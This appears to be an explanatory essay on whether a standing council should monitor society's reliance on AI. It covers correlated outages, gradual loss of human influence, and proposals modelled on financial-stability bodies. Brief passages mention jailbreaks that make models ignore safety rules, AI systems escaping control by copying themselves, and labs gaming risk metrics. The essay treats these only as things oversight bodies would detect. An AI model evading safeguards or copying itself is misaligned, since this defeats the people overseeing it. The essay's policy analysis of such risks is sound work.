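# Should there be a dedicated council to monitor society's dependence on AI?

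## What a council on AI dependence would watch

A council on AI dependence would be a standing public body that monitors how much a society relies on AI, roughly as financial stability boards monitor banking for dangers that no single bank or supervisor can see. Governments could create one, leave the job to existing regulators, or spend the effort on something else.

The council would monitor correlated reliance and human influence. Correlated reliance occurs when many institutions use the same or similar AI systems, so that one fault or outage affects them at the same time. Human influence is the extent to which people's choices still determine what an economy, a government or a culture does. Both rest on the idea of dependence, which is easy to confuse with heavy use.

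### Dependence is the cost of stopping

One organisation can use AI less than another and still depend on it more. In an office where everybody has a chatbot summarise meetings, people use AI all day long. If the chatbot vanished tomorrow, they would grumble and go back to taking notes. An ambulance service might consult a routing model far less often, but if it has let go the dispatchers who knew the roads, people could die if it lost the model.

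Scholars of international relations had the same trouble with the word decades ago, and *Interdependence and power*, by Baldwin, noted that many of them complained about a lack of conceptual clarity. One solution in that literature is to measure dependence by opportunity cost: a country depends on a trading partner to the extent of what it would lose by switching to its next-best option, regardless of how much the two trade. By the same measure, dependence on an AI system is what society would lose by doing without it, given the alternatives that actually exist. EU financial law already works this way. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (text in Advisera's *DORA Chapter 1 Article 3*) defines concentration risk as an exposure to technology suppliers that creates "a degree of dependency", such that a supplier's failure could endanger a financial firm's critical functions.

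Stopping can become harder even while use stays flat, because the alternatives to AI decay. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) models this for human skills. In its equations, people relearn a skill at a rate that depends on how much of it they still have, so a society that has handed a skill over completely recovers it at a rate close to zero. By the paper's own account, evidence supports the decay rates it uses but not yet the sharp thresholds it predicts. Stopping can also become harder politically. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, argues that the most visible downsides of restraint grow as AI becomes part of the economy, the military and daily life.

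In sociology, Emerson's power-dependence theory (1962) holds that one party's power over another rises with the other's dependence on what it controls and falls as the other finds alternatives. A customer with only one supplier is therefore in a weak position. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) applies this theory to AI assistants. The theory is also relevant to the second half of the council's mandate, where institutions gain new alternatives and the public loses power over them.

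### Correlated reliance: a hundred hospitals

Suppose 100 hospitals each use an AI tool for triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, and suppose each tool fails on 1% of days. If the hospitals use separate tools that fail independently, the number of failures on a given day follows the binomial distribution:

$$P(k \text{ failures}) = \binom{100}{k}(0.01)^k(0.99)^{100-k}$$

If 100 hospitals use different AI tools, and each tool fails independently on 1% of days, an average of one hospital a day has a failure. Ten or more hospitals have failures on the same day less than once in ten million days. If all 100 use the same tool, the average is still one failure a day, but every hospital is affected at once on an average of one day in 100, and none is affected on the other days.

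In an intermediate case, the hospitals buy 100 different tools that all run on one cloud service, which is down on 0.1% of days. Other, independent faults bring each hospital's total downtime to 1% of days.

| | Independent tools | Different tools, one cloud | One shared tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days on which a given hospital's tool fails | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Average failures per day, all hospitals | 1 | 1 | 1 |
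| Days with no failure anywhere | 37% | 40% | 99% |
| Days on which ten or more fail together | about 1 in 13 million | about 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |

The first two rows are the same in every column. A hospital manager could not tell from the hospital's own records which column the hospital was in, and neither could an inspector who visited all 100 hospitals and graded each on its own reliability. Only somebody who knows what the tools have in common could see the difference. That difference matters a great deal to patients, because a hospital with a broken triage tool can send ambulances to its neighbours, but not if the tools at all 100 hospitals are broken at once.

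The middle column is probably the most realistic. *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (Business Quarter, 2026) describes a study by Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen, which found that apparently independent AI systems often share infrastructure, data and ways of reaching decisions. A firm that signs with three AI providers as a precaution may therefore be less protected than it thinks. In the example, a shared fault that accounts for only a tenth of each hospital's failures makes a mass failure about 13,000 times as frequent.

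Complaint data from the internet-measurement company Ookla make a failure on 1% of days look like a reasonable assumption for a consumer product, but they don't show how often a hospital's own system would go down. Ookla counted the days on which US users' problem reports about a service ran at more than ten times that service's median. According to Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026), ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot had six such days between them in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude had 39 of the 51, and even ChatGPT's two were about 2% of the quarter. A bad day for complaints need not be a day-long outage, however. Ookla also took each median over the whole period of about 15 months, so a service that was gaining users would cross the threshold more easily towards the end.

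A shared tool can also keep running and be wrong everywhere at once, which is harder to notice than an outage. Danielsson and Uthemann, two economists who study financial crises, worry about this in banking. In *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (2023), they point out that training AI has large start-up costs and that talent, computing power and financial data are scarce, which pushes the industry towards a few large vendors. Banks that buy their analysis from the same vendors will tend to form the same beliefs and make the same trades, which feeds booms and busts. They also describe how reliance grows. People come to trust AI on tasks that suit it, with plenty of data and fixed rules, and the savings then tempt them to use it for harder tasks that suit it less, until it is both irreplaceable and a source of risk to the whole system.

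### What banking supervisors learned

Financial regulators distinguish between microprudential supervision, which looks at the soundness of each firm, and macroprudential supervision, which looks at the stability of the whole system. An inspector who grades hospitals one at a time makes the mistake of looking only at each institution. *Towards a macroprudential framework for financial supervision and regulation?* (Borio, 2003) compares banks to the securities in an investor's portfolio. A microprudential supervisor is equally concerned about a heavy loss on each security, regardless of how the losses are correlated. A macroprudential supervisor is concerned about a heavy loss on the whole portfolio, and so needs to know which securities tend to fall together.

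Making every firm sound is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a sound system. An economy can absorb some failures, and choices that are sensible for each firm can harm the system when many firms make them. In Borio's example, a bank that sees danger ahead prudently cuts its lending and sells assets, but when all the banks do this, prices fall and every one of them may end up worse off. The hospitals are in a similar position. Each might compare the triage tools on the market and buy the best, and if they all judge well, they all buy the same one.

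Before 2008 supervisors mostly did the microprudential half of the job, as Joyez, Massengo and colleagues (2025), in *European Systemic Risk Board*, recount, and the financial crisis of that year exposed the gap. Governments responded by creating or strengthening several bodies, three of which serve as models for a dependence council:

- The Financial Stability Board (FSB), with a secretariat in Basel, coordinates the work of finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the major economies and assesses weak points in the global financial system, under a charter, the FSB's *Charter of the Financial Stability Board* (2012), that creates no legal obligations.
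- The US Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) is a committee of federal and state financial regulators, with the Treasury Secretary in the chair, whose task under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 is to identify risks to the country's financial stability, as the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* explains.
- The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) brings together the EU's central banks and financial supervisors to detect risks to the whole financial system, and it can issue warnings and recommendations but cannot bind anyone to follow them.

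All three focus on finance. FSOC's statute, *Council authority*, covers risks from outside the financial marketplace only if they threaten financial stability. A hundred hospitals losing triage on the same morning would not obviously qualify.

### Human influence: the gradual disempowerment argument

The harm from simultaneous outages is easy to see, but the second half of the mandate rests on a less obvious theory. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest statement of it. Its hypothesis is that people could gradually lose influence over the systems that run their lives as AI replaces them in most roles, without a sudden takeover or any AI system seeking power.

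Economies and states serve people as well as they do partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues put more weight on a less visible reason, that these systems need people in order to function. Firms need workers, and wages turn workers into customers. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and they need most of the population to obey the law without being forced to. Human police can also refuse an order. Ideas, too, have needed people to hold them, so a creed that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them.

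The evidence cited to show that a government's need for its citizens matters comes from what political scientists call rentier states, whose governments live largely on oil or similar income. These governments depend less on taxing their citizens and can act more independently of them. This is the nearest thing the argument has to a historical test, but it is only a partial one, since an oil state still needs people to staff its ministries and army.

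AI weakens the need for human work. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to more complicated work. AI may come to compete across nearly all cognitive work, which would leave people much less to move on to. Competition then drives the change, even if no one intends the outcome. A company that insists on human judgement for every decision falls behind one that doesn't, and governments face the same pressure from rival governments. Firms and workers also stop investing in skills they expect machines to take over, which speeds up the change.

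Emerson's rule also applies to the public. People have had power over firms and governments because firms and governments depended on them, and AI gives those institutions an alternative to people.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that when one part of society tries to correct harm in another, it can make things worse. Suppose wages collapse, and the government taxes AI profits to pay everyone an income. Households can buy food again, but the state now supports people whose taxes it used to depend on, which gives it more power over them just as it needs them less. Meanwhile, companies that grow rich on automation can spend the money on lobbying and on shaping public opinion, which makes further automation easier. In this way, losses of human influence in the economy, culture and the state reinforce one another.

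All this could happen during a boom. GDP figures would look strong, and people might grow richer in absolute terms even as their share of economic decisions shrank. In a worse case, AI-driven activity would outbid people for land and energy, and they would struggle to afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues think this loss of influence could become irreversible, and they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

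The steps are not equally well supported. There is a good deal of historical support for the claim that institutions respond to those they depend on. The claim that AI will end this dependence is a forecast. By the paper's own figures, labour's share of US GDP stayed near 60% for over a century, through every earlier wave of automation, which shows both how much people stand to lose and how stable their position has been. It is disputed whether competition would push replacement so far. Handing over decisions also does not amount to losing control of them. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, observe that people may keep effective decision rights, replacement options and institutions able to revise the arrangement. A council would therefore have to find out whether people could still take a decision back and what they would lose by doing so. Kulveit and colleagues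 suggest quantities to track, such as AI's share of GDP, but it is far from settled that anyone can measure how reversible these decisions are.

### One mandate, two kinds of problem

Having one council monitor both kinds of dependence is appealing because a regulator looking at one firm at a time can't see either. Otherwise, the two have less in common than the word "dependence" suggests.

A shared outage unfolds in minutes or hours, so a council would need incident reports and somebody on call. Society would lose influence to AI over years, perhaps decades, so the council would also need long statistical series. An outage is obvious once it happens, even if the common supplier behind it was previously hidden, but a loss of influence might produce no event at all. Financial supervisors can study past crises, though not many. Danielsson and Uthemann cite a database in which a typical rich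 country has a systemic crisis one year in 43. A council would have no past cases of AI permanently disempowering a society to study.

The two problems differ most clearly in their remedies. For correlated reliance, these are mostly engineering and procurement measures, such as an independent second supplier or a tested fallback for when the usual AI system is off. To preserve human influence, Kulveit and colleagues discuss taxes on AI revenue, legal limits on what AI may decide and stronger democratic institutions. They expect the limits to serve mainly as stopgaps because everyone who obeys them gives up something valuable. Fixing one problem can leave the other unchanged. If the 100 hospitals replaced their single triage tool with five unrelated ones, the risk of a total failure would drop sharply, but doctors would have no more say over who gets seen first. Keeping staff who can do triage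 by hand would help with both problems but cost more.

So a body suited to one half of this work may not suit the other. Engineers and financial supervisors already know most of what the first half requires. The second half would need people with enough standing to tell a legislature during a boom that its voters are losing influence over the economy, and skill at tracing outages doesn't give someone that standing.

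## The case for a new council

In most countries, nobody is responsible for knowing how much society as a whole relies on AI. Health regulators know about hospitals, bank supervisors know about banks, and each AI company knows about only its own customers. Supporters of a new council think somebody should combine this information, and start before anything goes badly wrong.

### Why supporters want a new body

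Suppose the triage tool in the 100 hospitals runs on the same AI model as a port's scheduling software and a welfare office's claims-checking system. The health regulator might discover that the hospitals share a tool, but it has no reason to ask what the port uses. Even regulators that take AI seriously are limited to their own sector. In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board called on financial institutions to create safeguards against AI-related risks, according to PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Risk Catches Eye of Financial Stability Board* (2026). Those safeguards may well protect banks, but they don't cover ports or welfare offices.

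SRegulators' limited view of dependence on AI outside their own sectors matters more when there are few suppliers. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable* (2026) argues that a handful of companies now control capabilities on which governments, businesses and citizens depend. If a few companies sell to every sector, a regulator for one sector sees only some of each company's customers.

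AI companies can't see industry-wide problems on their own either. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) describes how a problem could build up unnoticed among the labs that develop the most advanced AI. If a jailbreak, a trick that gets a model to ignore its safety rules, works on one lab's system, it may also work on similar systems at other labs before any of them has finished its own review. Each lab sees only its own incident, so only someone who receives reports from all the labs can see the pattern. Labs may share model designs, training data, cloud providers and outside software, and staff move between them, so a fault at one lab can turn up at another in many ways.

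Supporters also argue that reporting has to exist before a crisis. Mehta points out that banking needed decades of regulatory reporting before supervisors could measure how closely the biggest banks were connected. A council that opened the week after a mass failure would have no list of who else used the faulty model and no record of how often it had failed before.

Early records are needed even more for human influence. Suppose that in 2027 officials at the welfare office can still overrule the AI on any claim, and often do. If nobody writes this down, nobody in 2037 will be able to show that it has stopped.

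History suggests that governments will wait for a crisis before they act. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) observes that lasting international regimes rarely come from foresight alone. The Chernobyl disaster led to agreement on nuclear safety norms, and the financial crisis of 2007–08 produced the Financial Stability Board and new bank rules. An AI crisis could likewise create a narrow opening for cooperation that had seemed impossible.

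A council would probably be hard to found before a crisis pushes governments to act. But this is also a reason to have a design ready, since governments in a hurry tend to use whatever proposals already exist. However, a slow loss of human influence may never cause a sudden disaster like Chernobyl that would prompt them to act.

### The Geotechnology Stability Board

In *The AI power paradox* (August 2023), Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman proposed an international body called the Geotechnology Stability Board. Bremmer is a political scientist who founded the consultancy Eurasia Group. Suleyman co-founded the AI lab DeepMind and was then running another AI company, Inflection.

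They wanted governments to adopt "technoprudentialism", which means finding and reducing AI's risks to global stability without stifling innovation. The word adapts "macroprudential". Their models were the Financial Stability Board, the International Monetary Fund and the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. In a video about the essay, Bremmer said that Americans, Chinese and Europeans work together in these institutions despite their conflicts because global finance is too important to break. Eurasia Group's *Technoprudentialism* (2023) concluded that AI governance could sit "above" geopolitics in the same way.

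The Geotechnology Stability Board would be one of three new institutions. A scientific panel, like the one that advises the United Nations on climate change, would establish the facts about AI. An arms-control regime would restrain the race between the United States and China. The board would deal with disruption by looking for weak points, coordinating national responses to them, and responding to AI crises before they spread. Like the Financial Stability Board, it would be technocratic, with officials and experts doing the work.

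Technology companies would also take part. Bremmer and Suleyman argued that governments neither understand nor control AI, so rules written without the companies would fail. They compared the biggest technology firms to systemically important banks, which are so large that financial supervisors have to deal with them directly. In the video, Bremmer described the board as a group of "national and technology actors" and said companies would not get equal votes. The essay also gave states a final veto over policy.

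The board's powers would go well beyond those of the Financial Stability Board, on which it is modeled. If somebody uploaded an extremely dangerous AI model, the new board would need clear authority to take it down or to direct national governments to do so. Rival governments may find it easy to cooperate in the Financial Stability Board partly because it can't order them to do anything. It is also unclear how much a takedown would achieve. Bremmer and Suleyman themselves noted that Meta's Llama-1 model leaked onto the internet within days of its debut, and that governments can do little to stop models from spreading once somebody has trained them.

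A dependence council would have a different purpose from the Geotechnology Stability Board, whose aim was geopolitical stability. Eurasia Group's *3 Governance Regimes for AI* (2023) justified the board by the risk that rogue actors would turn AI into a weapon. The essay opens in an imagined 2035 in which AI runs hospitals and operates airlines. That world is fragile because of terrorists with cyberweapons and mass unemployment among office workers, and the scenario doesn't mention the risk that all the hospitals might fail on the same day.

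Dependence comes up in the essay mostly as a relationship between countries. Most countries can't afford to build the most advanced AI, so their access depends on a few companies and powerful states. A council would need to know about this problem. But a country could have secure access to AI and peaceful relations with its neighbours while its citizens lost influence over how they were governed.

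### What Bremmer wanted in 2026

By July 2026 Bremmer was still comparing AI to financial crises, but his institutional plan had become less specific. *Why AI needs a global referee* (Bremmer, 2026) argues that neither the technology companies nor the US government can oversee AI alone. American rules by themselves would not work because startups already widely use Chinese models, which are cheap and increasingly competitive. Governments would have to find ways to monitor AI, warn one another of threats and prevent harmful uses. The published summary assigns these jobs to governments in general and doesn't mention a stability board.

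By 2026, the politics had changed more than the argument. In 2023 Bremmer and Suleyman hoped that Washington and Beijing could find common ground, at least on keeping dangerous models out of the wrong hands. Bremmer's *The world isn't governing AI fast enough* (September 2026) describes two countries that seem to be heading for confrontation.

China and 28 other countries founded a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2026, according to Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* (2026), while the United States was relying on executive power and on proposals from its AI companies. This split makes an international board independent of geopolitics look harder to build than it did in 2023. A national council, or one for a group of allies, would be a more realistic start.

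Bremmer has also moved closer to the question of human influence. At Davos in January 2026, Bremmer warned that AI could shape political outcomes in ways the world isn't ready for, according to GZERO Media's *Will AI change the balance of power in the world?* (2026). In November, Bremmer (2026) asked in *How AI is changing what it means to be human* how far people want to integrate AI into themselves and what would happen to money and status if they no longer had to work. Bremmer said people could end up "in service to the technology" if these questions go unanswered. This is close to the worry behind gradual disempowerment, but Bremmer presented it as a matter for public attention and did not propose a body to monitor it.

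### Mehta's early-warning system

Mehta's plan is narrower and much more detailed. It covers AI systems that labs use internally for research, testing and production work. It would not measure how much hospitals, governments or the public rely on AI. Mehta starts with internal use because labs often use their most capable models themselves before releasing them, and because few rules apply to tools that are never sold. A later phase could cover public releases.

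Even so, anyone designing a dependence council can learn from Mehta's system, because it puts numbers on the comparison with Basel III, the international rules that bank regulators agreed after the 2008 crisis. Just as Basel III requires a bank with riskier assets to hold more capital to absorb losses, Mehta's system would require a lab with riskier AI to take more precautions.

Lab staff, outside testers, independent researchers and government evaluators would send their findings to a government coordinator. They would report dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and signs that an AI system was escaping control, such as copying itself elsewhere. They would also report security breaches and hidden flaws in a model's behaviour. The coordinator would rank the reports by severity and pass each one to specialists who would already have a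 written plan for responding, such as cutting the system off from the network.

The coordinator would also look for matches between reports. If the same type of jailbreak worked at two or more labs within one reporting period, that would trigger an alarm. This part of the plan best answers the complaint that nobody sees the whole picture, but it is unproven. Mehta acknowledges that measurements of how labs are linked do not yet exist and that the reporting system would have to create them. The two US agencies Mehta has in mind also lack the power to make labs report, so the scheme would begin as a voluntary pilot.

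**Metrics.** Three numbers would determine how many precautions a lab had to take. Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR) estimates how much damage a model could do if it were misaligned, meaning that it pursued aims its developers did not intend:

$$\text{ECAR} = C \times A \times R$$

Here *C* is the effective computation used to train the model. *A* is its autonomy, or how freely it can act. *R* is its reach, the share of other systems and users it could affect. Autonomy and reach run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most autonomous or most widely deployed system in the industry. A powerful model in complete isolation would otherwise score zero, so Mehta sets a small minimum for reach once a model passes a certain level of capability.

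Cumulative Red-Team Hours (CRTH) measures how thoroughly experts have tested the model by attacking it:

$$\text{CRTH} = \sum_i h_i \times \iota_i \times \alpha_i$$

For each team of testers *i*, the formula reduces the hours worked (*h*) according to the testers' independence (*ι*) and access (*α*). An hour with full access to the model's internals counts in full, while an hour with only an ordinary customer's access counts as 0.2 of an hour.

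The Alignment Robustness Score (ARS) runs from 0 to 1 and measures how consistently a model behaves safely under attack or in unfamiliar conditions. Mehta gives no formula for it but would compute it from a standard set of tests.

### A worked example

Mehta applies the metrics to an invented system, Model X, which about 400 researchers use inside a lab. Training took 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Its autonomy is 0.70 because it has many tools and can work on long tasks, but can't release code by itself. Its reach is 0.15, since it can write to a software pipeline that feeds the lab's production systems. This gives:

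$$\text{ECAR} = 3\times10^{26} \times 0.70 \times 0.15 = 3.15\times10^{25}$$

The system would not use this figure, however. Each estimate comes with a range, which gets wider the less a lab discloses, and Mehta uses the top of the range. For Model X that means an autonomy of 0.85 and a reach of 0.25:

$$\text{ECAR} = 3\times10^{26} \times 0.85 \times 0.25 \approx 6.4\times10^{25}$$

In the example, the strictest tier begins at 5 × 10²⁵, and Model X falls into it only because of the uncertainty. Withholding information can therefore put a model in a stricter tier, which is a clever feature. But the uncertainty that decides the tier is about reach, the part of the formula closest to dependence. Mehta's explanation is slightly off because it emphasises the uncertainty about autonomy, which arises because the lab has disclosed only some of what the agent's tools can do. If the lab disclosed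 everything about the tools and settled autonomy at 0.70, with reach still at 0.25, the score would be 5.25 × 10²⁵ and Model X would stay in the strictest tier. If the lab settled reach at 0.15 instead, the score would drop below the threshold, to about 3.8 × 10²⁵, even with autonomy at 0.85.

The testing record looks better than it is:

| Testers of Model X | Hours worked | Independence | Access | Hours counted |
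|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lab's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractors | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| National AI safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The minimum for the strictest tier is 1,000 hours, so Model X is 412 hours short. The lab's own team would need nearly 1,400 more hours to make up the shortfall. The national institute could make it up in 1,030 hours with its present access, or in 412 with full access, so the lab has a reason to give the institute full access.

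Model X also scores 0.62 on robustness, below the minimum of 0.75, because its safe behaviour becomes less reliable on long tasks. The lab would have to isolate the model more strictly, stop it from writing to the software pipeline until an independent audit, and give it no new users or tools. The lab would also have to pay for more independent testing. The thresholds are illustrative, and no lab has tried the system.

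ECAR would need changing before a dependence council could use it. Mehta defines autonomy and reach relative to the industry's leaders, and considers this a strength because the scale moves with the industry. But if every company's AI doubled its reach in a year, every company's reach score would stay the same, even though society could have come to rely on AI twice as much. A council would need an absolute measure, such as the number of hospitals that could no longer do triage without AI.

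### Designation, surges and the limits of the analogy

Basel III has stricter rules for banks whose failure would threaten the whole financial system. Mehta would similarly designate some labs as "Systemically Important AI Institutions", based on their capabilities, their share of computing power and how far other systems depend on them. These labs would face heavier requirements across all their work, while small projects would have little paperwork. However, the test is whether a lab's failure would matter to the AI ecosystem rather than to the public, so a small company that supplied triage software to every hospital might not qualify.

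Requirements would also change over time. Bank regulators can make banks build up extra capital when lending is growing unusually fast, as a cushion for when the boom ends. Mehta's counter-cyclical controls would tighten when AI capabilities were advancing unusually fast and loosen when progress slowed. The main trigger would be growth in the designated labs' combined ECAR, along with faster signals such as benchmark results. Officials could depart from the index, but they would have to respond to it publicly and give their reasons.

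Mehta thinks that rules which visibly loosen in calm periods are more likely to survive a change of government, though this only helps if calm periods occur.

Mehta acknowledges that the banking analogy fails in several ways. Auditors can check a bank's capital against its balance sheet, but there are no accounts to check for AI capability. A bank that looks risky has to pay more to borrow, whereas no market continuously prices the risk a lab poses. Credit booms take years, while AI capabilities can change in weeks, so supervisors would have less time to think. A central bank can rescue a banking system by lending to it, but nobody has an equivalent remedy for a misaligned AI system that has already spread.

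The lack of a rescue strengthens the case for preparing early, but the other differences make it harder to prepare well. Mehta also recognises that labs could game the metrics, that the numbers could give false assurance and that a government could abuse the coordinator's position.

### How the proposals compare

Other proposals from 2026 would create more conventional regulators. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, wants a US-led standards body similar to FINRA, the private body that oversees US stockbrokers. The new body would vet frontier models before release and could slow the industry if necessary (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). In July, the Council on Foreign Relations judged that the industry and the US administration could soon agree on such a body (*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, 2026).

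Sunstein (2026), in *The AI Regulatory Commission*, prefers a US commission of about five members, which might have to report on AI's dangers within 90 days of its creation. Proposals often borrow from finance. Wagman (2026), in *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing*, for example, uses the international campaign against terrorist financing as a model.

Vetting models before release is worthwhile, but it would not solve the problem of the 100 hospitals, because official approval would give them another reason to buy the same tool. Mehta's coordinator might know that the lab's internal agent had access to the software behind the tool, but it would have no list of the hospitals. The Geotechnology Stability Board might get involved once the failure became an international crisis.

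| Proposal | What it would watch | Members | Information | Powers | Covers correlated reliance? | Covers human influence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geotechnology Stability Board (2023) | AI threats to geopolitical stability | Government experts, with technology companies at the table | Assessments of weak points | Coordinate governments; take down dangerous models | Only where it threatens stability | No |
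| Bremmer's global oversight (2026) | AI threats that cross borders | Governments | Warnings that governments share | Prevent harmful uses | Not specifically | Not specifically |
| Mehta's early-warning system (2026) | AI that labs use internally | Government coordinator and specialist groups | Incident reports and three metrics | Stricter controls on risky systems, voluntary at first | Only among labs | No |
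| Hassabis's standards body (2026) | Frontier models before release | US-led body | Vetting of each model | Slow the industry if necessary | Not its stated purpose | Not its stated purpose |
| Sunstein's commission (2026) | AI risks and dangers | Ideally about five commissioners | An early report on risks | Weak or strong, depending on design | Could be in the report | Could be in the report |

So far, no proposal has turned up for a body that covers both correlated reliance and human influence, though one may exist. Bremmer proposed a stability board in 2023, which comes close to the first, and warned in 2026 about serving the technology, which comes close to the second, but he has not combined the two.

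### What a combined mandate would need

A council with both jobs would have to begin with the services a society can't do without, such as emergency care, payments, electricity and welfare. It would need to know which AI systems each service used and what those systems ran on. Labs could supply some of this information, but much of it would have to come from the hospitals and welfare offices, because they know what they would do if the AI disappeared. The council would therefore need a legal right to ask them.

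The same register should also record what the AI decides. If a welfare office uses it to rank claims, the register should show whether an official can overrule the ranking, how often that happens, and whether the official has time to read the file. This would give the council its early record of human influence. The best reason for having one council instead of two is that the same institutions could report both who shares a supplier and who has handed over decisions.

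Plans for doing without AI would also serve both purposes. Mehta borrows the idea of a "living will", a bank's plan for closing down in an orderly way, and suggests that labs should have similar plans for retiring or shutting down a dangerous model. Writing such a plan would reveal hidden dependencies. A council could ask hospitals, as users of AI, to plan for a day when the triage tool is off. If a hospital found that only two nurses, both near retirement, still knew how to do triage by hand, it would learn how weak its fallback is and who can still make the decision without AI.

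The council could have one panel for outages and another, accountable to the legislature, for human influence, since the two jobs call for different people. The panels could share a register and staff.

The main danger in combining them is that outages would take up most of the council's attention, because they bring deadlines and pressure from angry ministers. The law should therefore require the council to publish a report on human influence every year, with a protected budget, however busy it is with other work. The law could also borrow Mehta's rule for capability surges and require the council, when a published measure moves sharply, to explain publicly what it thinks happened and whether anyone should act.

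## The case for using regulators that already exist

Bank supervisors already have legal powers, confidential records and staff who know the industry, all of which a new council would need years to acquire. Some people who worry about reliance on AI would therefore rather give existing regulators new rules than create a new body.

### Why leave it to the sectors

Dependence on AI hurts people through particular services. For example, a patient waits too long because the triage tool is down, or a shopper can't pay for groceries. How much harm an outage does depends on details that outsiders rarely know. A hospital inspector can find out whether the nurses could do triage by hand and how long the queue would be after an hour. The inspector also knows that an hour without triage is far worse than a week without AI-written discharge letters. A council for the whole of society would have to learn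 these details about hospitals, then about ports and courts, or ask the regulators who already know them.

Regulators can also make companies hand over information. A bank shows its supervisor its contracts because the supervisor can fine it or take away its licence. It will also tell the supervisor in confidence about a near miss that it would never publish. A council would have to ask the legislature for similar powers and then earn the same trust. It could also blur responsibility, because if two bodies oversee the same supplier, each may assume the other has dealt with a warning.

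Financial regulators have already started work on AI, and a new council would take a long time to catch up. In April 2026 a deputy governor of the Bank of England described the Bank's work in a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee (Breeden, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, 2026). The Bank surveys how financial firms use AI, and has set up a group with industry that is studying reliance on a few model providers. With foreign counterparts, it is developing simulations to find out when AI trading agents would all buy or sell together. By July it was exploring "kill switches" for trading, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026).

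### Borrowing from the rules for banks

Lenny Mendonca, a former economic adviser to the governor of California, and Martin Neil Baily, who chaired President Clinton's Council of Economic Advisers, have outlined how existing regulators could monitor society's dependence on AI. In a 2026 article, they compare the AI industry to banking before the 2008 financial crisis. They cite an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have about 88% of the business market for large language models. The Taiwanese company TSMC dominates the manufacture of the most advanced chips. Mendonca and Baily think the financial risk from this concentration is manageable if regulators adapt three ideas from the rules introduced after the crisis.

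Regulators would begin by requiring disclosure and designating the AI providers, cloud platforms and chip manufacturers that have become critical to the financial system. They would need better data than they have now, since the Financial Stability Board said in October 2025 that its members' monitoring of AI was at an early stage.

Mendonca and Baily's next proposal adapts capital requirements to AI by requiring backup systems instead. Since the crisis, the largest banks have had to hold enough equity and long-term debt to absorb their losses if they fail. Money helps less when an AI system fails, because a bank whose fraud-detection model is offline needs another model. Mendonca and Baily would therefore make important AI providers prove that they have backups and that their customers could switch to another provider in practice. They would also limit how much financial firms rely on one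 provider, much as regulators limit how much banks lend to one borrower.

Finally, regulators would run stress tests for correlated failures. They would write scenarios, such as the collapse of a major cloud provider or a political crisis that cuts off the supply of chips. Firms that use AI for critical work would have to show that they could cope.

The stress tests are probably the most important part, because a limit on each firm can leave the whole system exposed. Suppose 100 banks may each give no more than half of their fraud checks to any one AI provider, and they all split the work equally between the same two. If each provider fails independently on 1% of days, at least one is down on about 2% of days, and on those days every bank loses at least half of its checks unless it can switch.

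If the working provider can take over, the checks stop only when both providers are down, about one day in 10,000. But all 100 banks would switch at once, so the working provider would need capacity for twice its normal load. A bank that tested its backup alone would find that it worked, even if the provider lacked that capacity. Only a test in which all the banks switched together would reveal the shortage, and a financial regulator has the authority to organise one.

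Mendonca and Baily are too confident about how well the bank rules have worked. They point to a sharp fall in US bank failures after the reforms, but failures tend to decline after a crisis anyway, and the loss-absorbing requirement applies only to the very largest banks. Their chip comparison is also loose. They mention the 2024 earthquake in Taiwan, which temporarily disrupted production. A stopped factory makes chips scarce later but doesn't switch off models that are already running, so regulators would have more time to respond than in a cloud outage.

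### How AI adds to financial risk

The ESRB's scientific advisers have gone into more detail about the dangers. In December 2025, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, started from five familiar sources of financial crises:

- **Liquidity mismatch:** banks owe money on demand but have lent it for years, so they can't repay everyone at once.
- **Common exposures:** many institutions are vulnerable to the same shock.
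- **Interconnectedness:** one institution's losses spread to others.
- **Lack of substitutes:** a critical service has very few suppliers.
- **Leverage:** heavy borrowing makes booms and busts more extreme.

They then asked which features of AI could make these problems worse. They did not give the hospital examples below, but most of the mechanisms would also apply to the 100 hospitals that use AI for triage.

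| Feature of AI | Risk in finance | Possible equivalent in hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| A few providers dominate | One provider's failure affects many firms | Every triage tool runs on the same model |
| Firms use similar models | A shared flaw causes losses everywhere | Every tool misses the same symptom |
| People trust AI too much | Good results encourage excessive risks | Staff use a tool on children after testing it on adults |
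| AI acts quickly | Markets rise and crash faster | A faulty update changes thousands of decisions before anyone notices |
| Nobody can explain its decisions | Customers panic and run when they discover a flaw | Every hospital switches its tool off on the same day |

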